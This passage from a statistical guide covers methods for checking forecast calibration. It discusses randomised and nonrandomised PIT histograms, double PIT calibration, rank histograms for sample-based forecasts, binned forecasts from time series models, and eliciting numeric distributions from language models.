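| Stated probabilities (0, 1, 2) | Actual frequencies | PIT density from 0 to 0.5 | PIT density from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
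| 50%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both forecasts give the outcome 0 a probability of 50%, so both densities have their step at 0.5. One steps down and the other steps up by the same amount, so the pooled density is 1 everywhere.

The result for yes/no outcomes holds in the long run, but it doesn't make the randomised PIT a good test for them. In the example with 30% and 60% forecasts, the largest gap between the CDF of the PIT and the diagonal is only 0.025, so a KS test would need roughly 3,000 cases to detect it reliably. Comparing the event's frequency with the stated probability in each group would usually reveal the errors with about 200 cases. A reliability diagram makes this comparison across all stated probabilities, and for yes/no events it checks auto-calibration directly, without adding noise.

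## Checks for discrete outcomes that avoid random numbers

An evaluator can calculate the average of infinitely many randomised PIT histograms without drawing any random numbers. Czado, Gneiting and Held gave the method in *Predictive model assessment for count data* (2009), and several software packages implement it.

### The nonrandomised PIT histogram

Each case has a weight of 1, which the evaluator spreads evenly over the case's PIT interval, from F(y−) to F(y). The evaluator then works out how much of that weight falls in each bin and averages each bin's amount over all cases. Suppose a system forecasts next month's number of power cuts in three towns, and the histogram has four bins.

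| Town | Stated probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cuts | Actual cuts | PIT interval | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 10%, 20%, 50%, 20% | 2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.467 | 0.25 | 0.033 |

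Town A's interval is 0.4 long, and a length of 0.25 falls in the first bin, so that bin gets 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 of the town's weight. The last row gives the heights of the bars. With many calibrated forecasts, each height would be close to 0.25.

Software usually computes the bar heights from a curve. For any u between 0 and 1, let I(u) be the share of a case's weight at or below u. It is 0 if u is below the PIT interval, 1 if u is above it, and (u − F(y−))/(F(y) − F(y−)) if u is inside. The average of I(u) over all cases rises from 0 to 1, and each bar's height is the curve's rise across its bin. Paul and Meyer's code for the R package surveillance uses this method. It also gives a warning if a forecast assigned the observed count a probability of zero, because the PIT interval then has no length.

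Some published formulas for this method also contain errors. The formula on the help page for *pit_histogram_sample* subtracts the curve's value at a bin's upper edge from its value at the lower edge, which would make the bars negative. *Association between respiratory hospital admissions and air quality in Portugal* gives the correct formula for the bars but sets I(u) to 0 for all u up to F(y), when I(u) should be 0 only up to F(y−).

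The result equals the randomised histogram averaged over all random draws. A randomised PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, so its chance of landing in a bin is the share of the interval inside that bin, which is also the weight the bin receives. Kheifets and Velasco prove that the two methods also converge to the same distribution as the number of cases grows, whether the forecasts are right or wrong. Removing the random numbers therefore makes errors easier to detect in a limited sample, but it does not reveal errors that cancel out in the randomised histogram.

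### Why the usual critical values are too large

The ordinary chi-square and KS tests assume that each case contributes one uniform random value. The nonrandomised histogram instead spreads each case over an interval, so a calibrated forecaster's bars vary less than those tests assume.

In the earlier example, a system gave each of 200 machines a 5% chance of failure, and 20 failed. Each of the 180 working machines spreads its weight evenly over the range from 0 to 0.95, so in a 20-bar histogram the first 19 bars each hold about 9.5 cases and the last holds 20. The usual chi-square critical value, 30.1, is too high for this histogram, because the first 19 bars are always equal and the whole histogram depends only on the number of failures. The statistic here is 10.5, well below 30.1, but calibrated forecasts would produce a value that high only about three times in a thousand. A test using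 30.1 would not reject calibration until 27 machines had failed, whereas the correct 5% test rejects at 17.

The KS test has the same problem. For these forecasts, the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal is always at 0.95, and it equals the difference between the failure rate and 5%. With 200 cases, the usual critical value is 0.096, but a gap of 0.035 is enough to reject calibration for these forecasts.

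Kheifets and Velasco derive how much the curve varies in general. Take a point u inside the PIT interval of the count k. If the forecast is correct, I(u) has mean u and variance

u(1 − u) − (F(k) − u)(u − F(k−)) / p(k).

The first term is the variance for a uniform random value, and the second is the reduction from not randomising. The reduction is zero at the ends of each PIT interval and largest in the middle. For an event with a correct 30% forecast, "no" has the PIT interval from 0 to 0.7. At u = 0.35, the first term is 0.2275 and the reduction is 0.175, so the variance is 0.0525 and the curve's standard deviation is less than half what it would be with randomisation. Since the reduction depends on the forecasts, no single table of critical values can work for every forecaster.

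Some software nevertheless uses the standard benchmark. *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure*, the help page for the R function cocoPit, describes adding confidence intervals from "a standard chi-square goodness-of-fit test" to a PIT histogram for counts. If every forecast is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and the nonrandomised histogram has ten bars, the standard deviation of the first bar's height is 44% of what it would be for uniform values. Limits based on uniform values would be more than twice as wide as they should be for that bar, and many faulty forecasts would stay inside them.

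### Tests with the right critical values

Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed their histogram as a visual check without a formal test. Kheifets and Velasco supply one by simulating how the histogram's curve behaves when the forecasting model is correct:

1. Fit the model to the data and measure how far the curve is from the diagonal.
2. Simulate a new series of outcomes from the fitted model, feeding each simulated outcome into the next forecast if the model uses past outcomes.
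3. Fit the model again to the simulated series and measure the distance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject the model at the 5% level if the real distance is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

The refitting in step 3 is necessary because a model fitted to a set of outcomes matches them more closely than the true distribution would. Without refitting, the critical values would again be too large.

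They measured the distance by the largest gap, as in the KS test, or by the average squared gap, as in the Cramér–von Mises statistic. They also built a version for pairs of consecutive months, which multiplies each month's I(u) by the previous month's I(v), averages the products, and compares the result with uv. This version can detect dependence over time that the single-month curve misses.

To measure the tests' power, they simulated interest rate decisions that depended on the previous month's decision, then tested models that ignored this dependence. The table gives the rejection rates of 5% Cramér–von Mises tests for four versions of the model, all using simulated critical values.

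| Months of data | What the test uses | No random numbers | One set of random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Single months | 9–13% | 3–5% |
| 100 | Consecutive pairs | 88–93% | 23–34% |
| 200 | Single months | 10–16% | 5–8% |
| 200 | Consecutive pairs | 96–99.5% | 23–42% |

In the pairs test, removing the random numbers improved detection far more than doubling the data did. The single-month test stayed weak even without random numbers, because a model that leaves out the previous decision can still be right on average across months. When the models were correct, the tests without random numbers rejected them between 4% and 8% of the time, so the high power didn't come from a large excess of false alarms. No version could reliably distinguish probit from logit models, which use slightly different curves to turn the same predictors into probabilities.

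### The mid-point PIT

A simpler way to avoid random numbers is to give each case the midpoint of its PIT interval, M(Y) = ½[F(Y−) + F(Y)]. *Factor copula models for non-Gaussian longitudinal data* (2024) follows earlier work in using this method, and checks a model's fit by plotting the quantiles of the midpoints against their expected values.

Under a correct forecast the midpoints have the right mean, ½, but too small a variance. They lack the noise that makes up a share Σp³ of the randomised PIT's variance of 1/12, so their variance is

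(1 − Σp³)/12.

For an event with a correct 30% forecast, the midpoint is 0.35 with probability 0.7 and 0.85 with probability 0.3. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525, which matches the formula, (1 − 0.343 − 0.027)/12. This is below the variance of a uniform variable, 0.0833, so the midpoints are too close to 0.5 on average. An evaluator would normally take that as a sign that the forecasts were too wide.

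Comparing the variance of the midpoints with that of a uniform distribution can make an overconfident forecaster look calibrated. Suppose a system always forecasts a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of 1 for the number of power cuts, but the actual counts follow a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. The variance of the midpoints is then 0.085, close to the uniform value of 0.083. If the counts had been Poisson, it would have been 0.074. The mean of the midpoints falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.475, but an evaluator who checked only the variance would conclude that the forecasts were calibrated.

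The correct benchmark is easy to calculate because it depends only on the stated probabilities. The evaluator can average (1 − Σp³)/12 over the forecasts and compare the result with the average squared distance of the midpoints from ½. Midpoints are also useful when the evaluator needs a single reproducible number for each case, for example to plot over time and look for drift.

### Double PIT calibration

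The evaluator can also use the plain values F(Y) if they are compared with the right distribution. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* shows that, under a correct discrete forecast, the chance that F(Y) is at most s equals s only if s is a value that the CDF takes at one of the possible counts. For example, for a Poisson forecast with a mean of 1, the chance that F(Y) is at most 0.5 is 0.368, the probability of no power cuts.

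Yang built a check on this idea in *Double probability integral transform residuals for regression models with discrete outcomes* (2024), and Resin and colleagues, including Yang, extended it from counts to all real-valued outcomes. Let H(s) be the chance that F(Y) is at most s if every outcome follows its forecast, averaged over the forecasts. Let K(s) be the actual long-run share of cases in which F(Y) is at most s. The forecaster has double PIT calibration if H(s) = K(s) for every s between 0 and 1. The evaluator can calculate H from the forecasts alone by listing each value that F(Y) could take and its stated probability.

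Auto-calibrated forecasters always have double PIT calibration. Double PIT calibration is equivalent to probabilistic calibration for continuous forecasts, because H(s) is then s, and to auto-calibration for yes/no outcomes. But with three or more possible outcomes, a forecaster can have either double PIT calibration or probabilistic calibration without the other.

Suppose two systems forecast whether a parcel will take one, two or three whole days. Both issue the same three forecasts equally often. System A's frequencies come from an example by Resin and colleagues, and system B's come from the earlier parcel example with continuous delivery times.

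| Stated probabilities (1, 2, 3 days) | Actual frequencies, system A | Actual frequencies, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0%, 25%, 75% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 75%, 0% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

F(Y) can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It is 0.5 when the system gives the first forecast and the parcel takes one day, or when it gives the third forecast and the parcel takes two days. The stated probabilities of these outcomes are 50% and 25%, and each forecast is given in a third of cases, so F(Y) should be 0.5 in (50% + 25%)/3 = 25% of cases. For system A, the outcomes actually occur 0% and 75% of the time after those forecasts, so the share is (0% + 75%)/3, which is also 25%. For system B, they occur 50% and 10% of the time, so the share is (50% + 10%)/3 = 20%. The same calculation for the other values, and for the randomised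 PIT, gives the following shares.

| | F(Y) = 0.25 | F(Y) = 0.5 | F(Y) = 0.75 | F(Y) = 1 | Randomised PIT in each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| System A | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 16.7%, 33.3%, 16.7%, 33.3% |
| System B | 16.7% | 20% | 30% | 33.3% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

System A passes the double PIT check, although it gives a 50% chance of one-day delivery to parcels that never arrive that soon. Its errors cancel because the check groups outcomes by the upper end of their PIT interval and ignores the lower end. The randomised PIT uses both ends and detects the error. System B's errors cancel in the randomised PIT but change how often F(Y) takes the values 0.5 and 0.75. Resin and colleagues construct a set of six forecasts that satisfies quantile, threshold, probabilistic and marginal calibration but fails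 the double PIT check. They suggest using the double PIT check alongside probabilistic calibration for ordered discrete outcomes.

Double PIT calibration is named for the second transform used to check it. If the forecasts vary enough from case to case for F(Y) to have a continuous distribution, the evaluator can apply H to each F(Y). The resulting values are uniform exactly when the forecaster has double PIT calibration, so the evaluator can check for it by plotting them in a histogram.

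An outcome with a highest category needs an extra step, because F(Y) is always 1 in that category. The evaluator first checks that the share of outcomes below the top category equals γ, the average stated probability of such an outcome. Among those outcomes, H(F(Y)) should then be uniform between 0 and γ. Skipping the first step can hide a large error. Suppose a system predicts which of two days parcels will arrive. Its stated chances of first-day arrival are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, but parcels arrive that day twice as often as stated. Among first-day arrivals, H(F(Y)) is still uniform, because doubling every probability doesn't change their proportions. The first step reveals the error, since the average stated chance is 25% and the actual share is 50%.

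### Classes with no natural order

The PIT depends on the order of the outcomes. Storms, equipment faults and animals all cause power cuts, but these causes have no natural order. An evaluator can number them and calculate a PIT, but a different numbering may lead to a different conclusion about calibration.

We can see this in System B's numbers by replacing the three delivery times with three causes, in the order storm, equipment, animal. The table gives the share of randomised PIT values in each quarter of the range from 0 to 1.

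| Order of the classes | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, equipment, animal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Storm, animal, equipment | 25% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Equipment, storm, animal | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Average over all six orders | 23.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

Every row uses the same forecasts and outcomes. The three orders not listed are reversals of those in the table. Resin and colleagues prove that reversing an order mirrors the PIT histogram, which doesn't change whether it is flat, so an evaluator needs to check only half the possible orders.

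Resin and colleagues define three versions of probabilistic calibration for unordered classes. A forecaster is fully calibrated if the PIT is uniform in every order of the classes, partially calibrated if it is uniform in at least one, and average calibrated if the average of the PIT distributions over all orders is uniform. System B is only partially calibrated. This is weak evidence in its favour, since an evaluator who tried enough orders might find one in which the PIT looks uniform. The average version removes the choice of order and needs only one histogram, but errors in different orders can cancel. The full version is the strictest, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. Ten classes have more than 1.8 million orders even if each order and its reverse are counted as one, so Resin and colleagues suggest checking several orders, possibly chosen at random.

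Even full calibration doesn't guarantee that the stated probabilities are right. In one example, the PIT is uniform for every ordering of the classes, but classes that the forecaster gives a two-thirds probability occur 80% of the time.

For unordered classes, checking the stated probabilities directly is often better. Class-wise calibration requires that, for each class, among the cases where the forecaster gives it probability x, the class occurs in a fraction x of them. This check needs one reliability diagram per class. A simpler check, confidence calibration, uses only the highest stated probability in each forecast and needs a single diagram, but it can miss serious errors about the other classes. If a system always states 40%, 30% and 30% for three classes that occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, the probability of its top class is correct even though the second class is more common.

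Resin and colleagues propose combining confidence calibration with two other simple checks, marginal calibration and what they call modal calibration. Marginal calibration compares each class's average stated probability with its frequency. Modal calibration tests whether the class the forecaster considers most likely is the most common outcome in the cases where the forecaster names it. Either of these two checks would find the error in this example. They note that nobody has yet tried the combination in practice.

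### Choosing a check and simulating its benchmark

A reliability diagram is still the best check for yes/no events. When counts are large, the PIT intervals are short, so the choice of check hardly matters and the ordinary critical values are nearly right for the nonrandomised curve.

The nonrandomised histogram is most useful for small counts and limited data, but researchers still often randomise in such settings. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* compares a neural network with simpler models in Freetown, Sierra Leone. It uses the randomised PIT and warns that uniformity tests may have little power in small samples. Kheifets and Velasco's results suggest that avoiding the random draws would recover some power if the counts are small.

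A PIT histogram doesn't show directly which counts the system got wrong. In *A diagnostic plot for assessing model fit in count data models*, Einbeck and Wilson (2016) check whether each count occurs a plausible number of times under the forecasts. Suppose a system forecasts the number of power cuts in a month with a Poisson distribution, using a mean of 0.5 for each of 100 towns and a mean of 2 for each of another 100. The expected number of towns with no power cuts is 60.7 + 13.5, or about 74, with a standard deviation of 6. If 90 towns have none, the system has underestimated the chance of a month without power cuts. The topmodels documentation recommends a similar plot for counts, the rootogram, which compares observed and expected frequencies. These plots check marginal calibration, so they can miss errors that cancel between towns.

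For any of these checks, the evaluator can simulate the benchmark from the forecasts. They keep the forecasts fixed, draw one outcome at random from each, and calculate the same statistic as for the real outcomes. After 999 repetitions, they count the simulated statistics at least as extreme as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value. The statistic can be the largest gap between the nonrandomised curve and the diagonal, the spread of the midpoints, the largest difference between H and K, or the coverage of the prediction intervals. The simulation uses random numbers, but with enough repetitions two analysts will get almost the same p-value.

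If the system didn't see the outcomes in advance, the evaluator doesn't need to refit anything, so the simulation takes much less computation than Kheifets and Velasco's procedure. But drawing each outcome separately assumes that the outcomes are independent given the forecasts. If one storm can cut the power in 20 towns, the evaluator has to draw the towns' outcomes together from a forecast of their joint distribution.

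## Forecasts made of samples or bins

The duration of a drive to the airport is continuous, but a forecast of it may be discrete. A system that gives ten samples puts a tenth of its probability on each, and a system that divides time into bins may give a CDF that rises only in steps. Randomising within jumps, the remedy for discrete outcomes, doesn't help here because the outcome almost never falls exactly where the CDF jumps.

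### The rank of the outcome among the samples

Suppose a system's predictive distribution is continuous and correct, and the system draws m independent samples from it. The outcome is then one more independent draw from the same distribution, and nothing distinguishes it from the samples. If we sort all m + 1 numbers, the outcome is equally likely to be in any place, so

P(rank = r) = 1/(m + 1) for r = 1, 2, …, m + 1.

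This holds for any continuous distribution, so an evaluator can pool the ranks from different questions if each forecast has the same number of samples. Arnold and colleagues call such a forecaster rank calibrated if the ranks are uniform.

The empirical CDF of the samples, evaluated at the outcome, is instead the share of samples at or below it, which is (rank − 1)/m. With ten samples, this can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, each with probability 1/11. The mean is 0.5, the same as a uniform variable's, but the variance, (1 + 2/m)/12, is 20% larger. About 9% of the values are exactly 0 and another 9% are exactly 1. A 5% KS test on 500 such values would nearly always reject a perfect forecaster.

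Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show this happening with software that works. They applied an older check, based on the share of samples below the true value, to a linear regression that the statistical program Stan fits very accurately. The histogram was far from flat. The older check also converted each share to the scale of a normal distribution, where 0 and 1 become infinite. Their alternative draws a parameter from the model's prior distribution, uses that parameter to simulate data, runs the software on the data and records the parameter's rank among the resulting samples. For the same regression, the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution.

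The samples must be independent. Correlated samples cluster, so the outcome falls below or above all of them too often, and the histogram has spikes at both ends. Talts and colleagues saw signs of this in the Stan example too. A language model that lists ten guesses in one reply has the same problem, because each guess can depend on the ones before it. Requesting each guess separately avoids this dependence.

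Even with independent samples, the rank gives only a rough estimate of the PIT value from the underlying distribution. For the 58-minute drive, that value was 0.79, but the share of ten samples at or below 58 has a standard deviation of 0.13 around it. The empirical CDF is also not a correct forecast. Resin and colleagues point out that it is marginally calibrated, since it averages to the true distribution over repeated draws, but not auto-calibrated. It assigns zero probability to values outside the range of the samples, where outcomes sometimes fall.

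### Why the range of a few samples covers too little

The outcome lies between the smallest and largest sample when its rank is neither 1 nor m + 1. That leaves m − 1 of the m + 1 equally likely ranks, so for a correct forecaster

coverage of the range = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

| Samples | Coverage of the range from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |
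| 199 | 99% |

Suppose an evaluator asks a model each of 200 questions five times and treats the range of its answers as a 90% interval. Even if the model's distributions are right, only about 133 of the true answers will fall inside the intervals, rather than the expected 180. Building the intervals this way makes a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

The interval from the j-th to the k-th smallest of m samples covers (k − j)/(m + 1) of outcomes. With 99 samples, the interval from the 5th to the 95th smallest covers exactly 90%.

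Most software interpolates between samples instead. Under the most common rule, the p-quantile is at position 1 + (m − 1)p in the sorted list, and a central 90% interval covers about 0.9(m − 1)/(m + 1) of outcomes. This formula is exact for a uniform distribution and close for a normal one. With 16 samples, the coverage is only about 80%. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) uses interpolated intervals from 16 samples and warns that 90% is not the exact benchmark for them. Its samples were too narrowly spread, but the evidence for this is their ranks and a measure of spread corrected for the number of samples.

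Using ranks to measure the coverage of a PIT band also changes the benchmark. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) used 50 samples per object and counted how many were below the true value, which gives 51 possible counts. The band from 0.05 to 0.95 includes 45 of them (3 to 47), so a calibrated forecaster has about 88% coverage. The audit uses this figure as its benchmark instead of 90%.

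Using few samples also distorts reliability diagrams for yes/no events. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) notes that small sets of samples tilt the curve so that the system looks overconfident, especially when the event is hard to predict. Suppose the true chance of a drive longer than an hour varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, and a system that knows this chance draws five samples each day. On days when no sample exceeds an hour, the stated probability is 0, but the drive takes longer than an hour on one such day in seven. When all five samples exceed an hour, the stated probability is 100%, but the drive takes that long on only six such days in seven. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) treats this distortion as a systematic bias that needs correcting, separate from the chance variation caused by having few cases.

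### The rank histogram

A rank histogram counts how often the outcome takes each rank among the samples. It comes from weather forecasting, where an ensemble typically has 20 to 50 runs of the same model, each from slightly different starting conditions. A training page by UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts for one place, ranging from 40°F to 54°F. These divide the temperature scale into 11 bins, including one below 40°F and one above 54°F, and the histogram counts how often the observed temperature falls in each bin.

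*A method of producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* (Anderson, 1996) described these bins as equally likely to contain the truth. Anderson used them to show that a climate model's simulations of the upper atmosphere varied too little. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (Heinrich, 2020) credits Anderson, Hamill and Colucci, and Talagrand and co-authors with proposing the idea independently. Weather centres often call the rank histogram a Talagrand diagram.

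The shapes have the same meanings as in a PIT histogram, and Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) shows that they can mislead in the same ways. It also describes two other problems. First, measurement errors widen the spread of the recorded outcomes. If a forecast of the true temperature is correct but the thermometer's errors have half the forecast's standard deviation, 90% intervals cover only 86% of readings, even with unlimited samples. The evaluator can correct for this by adding random errors of the same size to every sample. Second, an ensemble can have flat histograms for the temperatures in two towns but misjudge how those temperatures vary together. A rank histogram of the difference between them may reveal this.

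If k samples are below the outcome and N are equal to it, the evaluator should draw the outcome's rank at random from k + 1 to k + N + 1. For example, if the samples are 45, 50 and 50 minutes and the drive takes 50, the rank is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. WeatherBench 2's *weatherbench2.metrics.RankHistogram*, a tool for checking AI weather forecasts, breaks ties at random by default.

The definition that Arnold and colleagues print leaves out the lowest of the tied ranks, so it would give only 3 or 4 here. They also state that

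rank = 1 + ⌊m · PIT⌋,

where the PIT is the randomised value from the empirical CDF and the brackets mean rounding down. This is right when there are no ties. In the example, however, the PIT is drawn from between 1/3 and 1, so the formula gives a rank of 2 or 3 and never 4. The difference matters when ties are common. For solar power at night, every sample and every outcome is zero, so the printed definition would never give rank 1 and the formula would never give rank m + 1.

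### When the bins don't divide the ranks

Twenty samples give 21 possible ranks, which can't fill ten bins equally. If the evaluator sorts the shares 0, 0.05, …, 1 into ten bins of width 0.1, the last bin contains 0.9, 0.95 and 1, while every other bin contains two values. A calibrated forecaster then has 14.3% of cases in the last bar and 9.5% in each of the others, which wrongly makes it look as if outcomes are often higher than forecast. With 1,000 cases, an ordinary chi-square test would usually reject the forecaster's calibration. The artefact shrinks as the number of samples grows, but even with 100 samples the last of ten bars is 10% taller than the others.

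The simplest solution is to choose the number of samples, m, so that the number of bins divides m + 1, the number of possible ranks. For ten bins, 19 or 99 samples work. Talts and colleagues recommend 999 samples instead of 1,000, or preferably 1,023, because the resulting 1,024 ranks can be halved repeatedly. WeatherBench 2 accepts only bin counts that divide the number of ranks.

An evaluator who receives a fixed set of samples may not have this choice. Heinrich notes that the popular ensemble sizes 10, 30 and 100 all give a prime number of ranks, and suggests replacing each rank by

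(rank − 1 + U)/(m + 1),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a calibrated forecaster the result is exactly uniform, so any number of bins will do. Heinrich describes it as identical to the randomised PIT of the empirical CDF, but the two differ whenever the outcome doesn't equal a sample. If the outcome is above all ten samples, the randomised PIT is exactly 1, while Heinrich's formula gives a value between 10/11 and 1. To avoid random numbers, the evaluator can spread each case evenly from (rank − 1)/(m + 1) to rank/(m + 1), as in the nonrandomised PIT histogram.

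A histogram with fewer bins is often easier to judge. Heinrich had more than 15 statisticians label 432 histograms as uniform or not, and used their decisions to estimate how much unevenness people accept. With 100 cases and more than nine bins, a viewer has at least a one-in-three chance of wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster. With 60 cases, the same is true above six bins. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 cases per bin.

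Formal tests should generally use all the ranks, because merging them discards information. The confidence band of Säilynoja and colleagues also works for ranks. The evaluator divides each rank by m + 1 and checks the curve only at multiples of 1/(m + 1), where the number of cases at or below each point is still binomial.

### Models that put probability on bins

Some AI systems divide the number line into bins and assign a probability to each. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes two time series foundation models that do this. Such models learn from many existing series and can then forecast new ones without further training. Chronos-T5 converts values into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, and predicts a probability for each of 4,096 bins. TabPFN-TS also assigns probabilities to fixed intervals, but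 spreads each probability evenly within its interval. Its CDF therefore rises in straight lines, while that of Chronos-T5 rises in steps.

With a staircase, the PIT depends on where the steps are. If F(y) adds up only the bins that lie wholly below y, it leaves out the outcome's own bin, and the mean under a correct forecast is

½ − ½ Σ p²,

where p runs over the bin probabilities. The earlier forecast of the drive time had four bins with probabilities of 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, which gives a mean of 0.36. A calibrated system would seem to forecast drives that are too long. Placing each step in the middle of its bin removes most of this bias, but the PIT still takes only a few values.

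The evaluator can fix this by replacing the outcome with the bin that contains it, which makes the outcome discrete, like the forecast. A drive of 58 minutes then has the PIT interval given earlier, from 0.50 to 0.84, and the randomised PIT and the nonrandomised histogram work as they do for counts.

A CDF like that of TabPFN-TS is continuous, so it needs no such step. If the bin probabilities are right, the CDF is right at every bin edge, and any errors stay inside the bins. The PIT is exactly uniform if outcomes are also spread evenly within each bin.

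How fine the bins must be depends on the width of the forecast and the number of cases. If the forecast's CDF is a staircase, the CDF of the PIT can differ from the diagonal by as much as the probability of the fullest bin. With 1,000 cases, the KS test's critical value is 0.043, so the fullest bin should hold much less than 4% of the probability, perhaps 1%. For a normal forecast, this means bins no wider than a fortieth of the standard deviation. The bins can be much wider if the probability is spread within them. Even when they are a full standard deviation wide, the difference from the diagonal is at most about 0.03.

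Even a large number of bins can be too coarse for a narrow forecast. Suppose 4,096 equal bins cover a range of 30 units, so each is about 0.007 wide. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts about 3% of its probability in its fullest bin, but one with a standard deviation of 0.01 puts up to 29% there. A forecast that narrow could be for a series that barely changes from day to day.

Chronos-T5's forecasts have sampling error as well as error from its bins. The model predicts one step at a time, and its probabilities for the second day depend on the value it drew for the first. To estimate the distribution for a later day, the evaluator has to sample many paths. The 2026 evaluation drew 100 paths per forecast and read the nine deciles (the 10% to 90% quantiles) from them. It measured calibration error as the average gap between the share of outcomes at or below each predicted decile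 and that decile's nominal share.

Even a correct forecaster shows some error on this measure when its forecast consists of few samples. With m samples and the usual interpolation, the share of outcomes at or below its p-quantile is off by about (1 − 2p)/(m + 1). The average size of this error over the nine deciles is 2.1 percentage points with 20 samples and 0.4 with 100. The evaluation varied the number of samples for three models, including Sundial, whose predictive distribution is available only through the whole paths it generates.

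| Model | Error with 20 samples | With 100 samples | With 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 5.0 points | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 10.8 points | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.9 points | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The errors barely fell after 100 samples, so sampling explains little of them.

### Numbers that a language model writes digit by digit

A language model that answers with a number also defines a predictive distribution, even if nobody asks it for one. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

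Suppose a model writes drive times in minutes as exactly two digits, with one token per digit. It assigns a 48% chance to a first digit below 5 and a 35% chance to a 5. After a 5, it assigns an 84% chance to a second digit below 8 and an 8% chance to an 8. The probability of an answer below 58 is then 0.48 + 0.35 × 0.84 = 0.774, and the probability of exactly 58 is 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.028. If the drive took 58 minutes, the PIT interval runs from 0.774 to 0.802. To calculate it, the evaluator needs only the token probabilities for the first digit and for the second digit after a 5.

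The calculation gets harder if the number of digits isn't fixed. A first digit of 5 could begin 5, 58 or 580, so it doesn't show whether the answer is above or below 58, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of many strings. If the evaluator can't see the token probabilities, the usual alternative is repeated sampling, and the benchmarks for ranks apply.

A model may round its sampled answers more coarsely than the outcomes are recorded. Suppose its underlying distribution for the drive is normal with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, but it rounds every answer to the nearest ten minutes. About 38% of its samples are then exactly 50, and 69% are at or below 58, compared with 79% without rounding. Drives of exactly 50 minutes tie with many samples and need random ranks. For the other drives, the evaluator should round the outcomes in the same way, because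 the forecast's cumulative distribution rises only at multiples of ten. A drive of 58 minutes becomes 60, and its PIT interval runs from 0.69 to 0.93. Comparing the last digits of the samples with those of the outcomes would show whether rounding is necessary.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. If each digit is a token, generating a four-digit number and the separator after it takes five steps, so 100 samples take 500. A model that reasons before answering has to repeat its reasoning for every sample.

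Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, tested whether the distribution can be read from the model's internal state before it writes anything. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open language model, a series of numbers as text and recorded the activity of its last eight layers at the final token. Using 100 samples from the language model for each series, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's next number from this activity. The probe first predicts the number's order of magnitude and then its value on that scale.

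On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the language model's samples. Using a single pass through the model, a similar probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

The probe did worse on real data, for which Piskorz and colleagues used about 45,000 sequences from 31 datasets, such as air passenger numbers and US births. The 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples when the probe had trained on other sequences from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series. They suspect the main reason is the range of magnitudes in the samples, from about a thousandth to ten trillion.

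These percentages measure how well the probe reproduces the language model's distribution, not whether that distribution is right. If the model were overconfident, a perfect probe's 90% intervals would contain 90% of the model's samples but a much smaller share of the actual outcomes. To check calibration, the evaluator must still compare the probe's quantiles with outcomes, and a mismatch could come from either the probe or the model. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity and a new probe for each model, and training each probe requires the repeated sampling that the probe is meant to replace.

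## Forecasts given as a few quantiles or a single interval

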